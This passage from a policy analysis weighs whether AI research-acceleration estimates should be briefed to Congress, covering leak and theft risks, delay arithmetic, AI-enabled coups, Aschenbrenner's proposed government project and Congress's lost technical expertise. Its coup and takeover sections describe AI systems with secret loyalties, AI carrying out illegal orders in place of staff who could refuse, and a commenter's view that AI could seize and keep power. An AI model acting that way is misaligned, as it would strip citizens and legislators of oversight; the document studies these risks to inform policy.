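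A precise, current figure could still do harm. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to accelerate their own research. A foreign government might react the same way to a leaked speed-up estimate and take more risks to catch up.

Theft is the more serious worry. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out that a country that steals only released models will stay months behind, so it has to steal unreleased ones to catch up. A model that can do research is also worth more to a thief than a chatbot. They doubt that companies are ready to prevent such theft. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, the highest of which should withstand the world's best attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as meeting the second-lowest.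 If a leak identified which unreleased model was doing the research, spies would know what to look for.

Delaney and Acharya nevertheless want companies to tell the government more, because policymakers are "flying blind". They call the months before a model's release an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can fix the weaknesses the model can find. People can't use the buffer if they don't know it has started, and it may end before a legislature that has to pay for the repairs passes its next budget.

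### Giving the size without the methods

A briefing on AI acceleration can leave out most of what a rival would want. Officials can give the speed-up factor, its uncertainty and its recent trend without describing any training techniques. IFP lists other useful measures, such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI instead of people. Where a raw number is sensitive, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies normalise it. For example, a company could set its internal computing in January at 100 and report 150 in June. Legislators would learn that the company's computing had grown by half, but not how many chips it had.

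This is probably the difference that most favours informing legislatures, because it lets officials separate what matters for policy from what would be useful to a thief. The separation isn't perfect, and IFP makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, because even a general description might help them.

A number without evidence is also hard to check or even understand. Stix and colleagues imagine an AI system that triples a company's rate of progress in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. In their example, efficiency improved threefold each year before the system and improves ninefold each year with it. Because these gains multiply, a ninefold gain is two years of threefold gains in one, so the system that "triples" progress has a research speed-up factor of 2.

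### How much progress a delay covers

Under the Gang of Eight rule, the full committees can wait 180 days for access or an explanation. The rule doesn't cover a company's research, but it shows how long a delay Congress has considered tolerable. Multiplying a delay by the research speed-up factor gives the time the same progress would take at the ordinary pace.

| Delay | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
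|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours, the limit proposed after the Iran arms sales | 4 days | 6 days | 20 days |
| 180 days, the period in the Gang of Eight rule | 1 year | 18 months | About 5 years |
| Almost 10 months, from Reagan's finding to its exposure | 19 months | Almost 2½ years | About 8 years |
| 4 years and 7 months, from Bush's surveillance order to the full committees' briefing | 9 years | 14 years | 46 years |

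The largest numbers are unrealistic, since a factor of 10 is unlikely to hold steady for years. With METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, the 180-day delay would cover between 8 and 18 months of progress. The factor may also change while legislators wait. If it rose steadily from 2 to 4 over the 180 days, it would average 3, and the delay would cover 18 months of progress. An official who assumed at the start that the factor would stay at 2 would have expected 12 months.

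At the ordinary pace, the length of the engineering tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months, so it grows 1.8-fold during a 180-day delay. If progress were three times as fast, it would grow almost sixfold in that time, and if progress were ten times as fast, about 350-fold, if the trend lasted that long. A committee that approved a company's safeguards at the start of the delay would end up relying on a judgment made about very different models. However, armies, hospitals and power grids change far more slowly than models do, so five years of AI progress in six months would not bring five years of consequences in the same period.

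### Stale briefings and slow laws

The same arithmetic is a reason not to rely on legislators. If AI research speeds up by a factor of 3, a quarterly briefing is nine months of ordinary progress out of date by the time of the next one. Laws take much longer than that. Congress took 31 months to pass a lasting law on the NSA's wiretapping after *The New York Times* revealed it. At the faster pace, AI would make almost eight years of ordinary progress in that time, and the law might regulate systems that nobody used any more. A defender of executive-only disclosure can therefore argue that only a president could act in time.

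However, a president's briefing goes out of date just as quickly as a legislature's, and the remedy for both is more frequent updates. Legislators can also do useful things without passing a law, such as questioning officials or delaying a nomination.

Congress could also do the slow work in advance. IFP proposes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, write guidelines with advice from companies. These would include "if-then" commitments, in which a measured level of capability or risk triggers a prearranged response, though IFP does not ask the government or companies to bind themselves to any particular set. A law on notifying Congress could work the same way, requiring an agency to tell the committees within days of estimating that a company's factor has passed 3. Such a law would be weak because the factor is hard to measure. When the plausible range for one company runs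 from 1.3 to 3, an agency that preferred not to report could usually find an estimate below the threshold.

### How exclusive access could remove the usual checks

Some researchers think the harm from secrecy about AI could go beyond hidden mistakes. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a government. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and they can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI systems could do those people's work, the plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

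They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. AI acceleration makes exclusive access more likely, because the gap between a company's unreleased models and everyone else's grows as its research speeds up. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson discussed how heads of government might exploit such access.

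In March 2004, Bush changed the surveillance programme because senior officials threatened to resign, not because the Gang of Eight stopped him. AI systems doing the same work would not threaten to resign, so this check could disappear unless developers had trained the systems to refuse illegal orders.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers tell several independent groups what their systems can do and give them access to the most powerful ones. They want governments to watch for dangerous capabilities inside agencies as well as companies. They also oppose merging AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. In the United States, sharing information with independent groups has to include telling Congress and perhaps the courts, because the NSA and the Commerce Department both answer to the president.

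There are good objections to this argument. It concerns AI more capable than today's, and IFP calls the risk of concentrated power speculative, though it says policymakers should take it seriously. An official planning to seize power would also lie to the Gang of Eight, as officials lied to Lee Hamilton about Oliver North. A briefing helps only if legislators can compare it with what the company tells them. Sharing access rather than information also gives more people dangerous capabilities.

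People also dispute whether focusing on human plotters distracts from the danger that AI systems themselves might seize power. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that the two dangers go together. On this view, plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could hardly use other people to supervise it, so the AI could easily keep the power.

The release of Claude Mythos partially tested the argument. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Anthropic limited that danger by giving access to selected defenders first. According to the post, this is a useful precedent, but it let a few people at a private company decide who could prepare. Keeping a powerful model from the public therefore replaces some of the risk of misuse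 by outsiders with a risk of misuse by insiders.

### Power that grows out of sight

Stix and colleagues describe a related danger that begins inside a company. Until now, outsiders could anticipate a big advance by watching for the hardware it needed, such as new data centres and large chip orders. If AI speeds up research mostly by improving software, a company could make enormous progress on the machines it already has, without any "externally visible warning shots".

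In one example, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the company's next model. They may start with harmless projects and gradually start using the model for their own ends. Misconduct in an ordinary company needs many employees and leaves written records, but here the model does the employees' work. Regulators act too slowly to interfere, and staff who object have little bargaining power once the company no longer needs their labour.

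In 2026 METR found acceleration at Anthropic that public benchmarks had not shown, which supports the claim that outsiders may not notice it. No public evidence suggests that anyone at Anthropic used the faster progress to gain political power. It's also uncertain how far software can improve without more computing power for experiments, and the machines that provide it would be visible.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies report the capabilities, test results and safeguards of their internal systems to selected outsiders, including the relevant government agencies. That would help the government catch company leaders seeking power for themselves. It would not help against officials who wanted the same power, unless somebody outside the executive also saw the reports.

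### Leopold Aschenbrenner's government project

The best-known case for developing AI in secret under government control comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The AI companies might stay private and work under contract, as Boeing does for the military.

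Much of Aschenbrenner's argument is about spies. He thinks no company can protect its models against the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and that only the state can impose the necessary vetting and surveillance on staff. Another part is about who should be in command in what he calls the "fog of war". He imagines leaders who want to delay training their next model by three months because of ambiguous signs that it may be unsafe, just as they learn that China has stolen the current one. He doubts ordinary regulation could cope with such decisions, and doesn't trust a chief executive to make them.

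These are strong arguments for tight security and quick decisions, but Aschenbrenner, the most prominent advocate of a closely guarded project, does not conclude that only the executive branch should be informed. He expects Congress to take part, both to provide trillions of dollars and for "checks-and-balances". In a footnote he says that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, overlooking the seven congressional leaders whom Stimson briefed, and adds, "We probably shouldn't repeat that here". He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

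Aschenbrenner wanted Congress to be involved and predicted that it would be, but the prediction may not hold. In a May 2026 review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that most of the technical predictions had held up, but that the companies had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions. Both could still happen before 2028, but if private investors keep paying, the project won't need Congress's money. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that a president might be able to take control through the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. The president would then be using a law that Congress passed long before anyone had such a project in mind.

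Aschenbrenner and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) both warn that a few people could misuse advanced AI, but they disagree about whom to fear most. Aschenbrenner worries that an AI company's chief executive could overthrow the government. He trusts the institutions that have restrained American presidents for more than two centuries, and gives generals' refusal to follow illegal orders as one example. *AI-Enabled Coups* in effect replies that this restraint depends on generals and soldiers, whose work AI might take over. If that is right, a government project would need more oversight from Congress than the Manhattan Project had, because fewer people inside it could refuse.

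### Who in Congress could check the figures

A legislator who hears that research has doubled in speed needs somebody who can ask how the company measured the speedup and whether it accounted for growth in computing power. Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment to help with such questions, but closed it in 1995. Transformer reports that without the office, lobbyists, companies and outside groups supply much of the expertise.

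Congress has also cut its general staff. R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress* puts committee staff 33 percent below its 1994 level and support agency staff 39 percent below. Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* reports that the two main support agencies lost about a third of their staff between 1994 and 2015. One of those agencies, the Congressional Research Service, has about 400 analysts and lawyers to cover all the subjects Congress deals with, according to Legis1, a website about Congress.

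AI could make up for some of the shortage, but Congress has been slow to adopt it. The research service spent two years testing six language models on summaries of bills. In June 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that AI could not yet replace human expertise in analysing legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reported in March that the Library of Congress, which includes the service, wanted $5.4 million for its own AI system. The acting librarian, Robert Newlen, warned that without one "we will be left behind, as will Congress".

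One proposal for rebuilding the expertise is the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from July 2026 that would create a science and technology adviser's office within Congress. Transformer lists other options, including more money for committee staff and more technology assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes.

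Legislators who can't judge a figure may panic over it or ignore it, which is a real objection to briefing them. But the executive has the same problem, and nobody treats that as a reason to stop briefing the president. IFP thinks the US government as a whole lacks the institutions to follow automated AI research, and proposes that CAISI have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff.

Checking a briefing also takes far fewer people than testing the models. Two or three cleared specialists on each intelligence committee could read a METR report, question its assumptions and tell members which numbers to distrust. They could not help if the president limited the briefing to eight congressional leaders under the rules that kept Jay Rockefeller from consulting staff in 2003.
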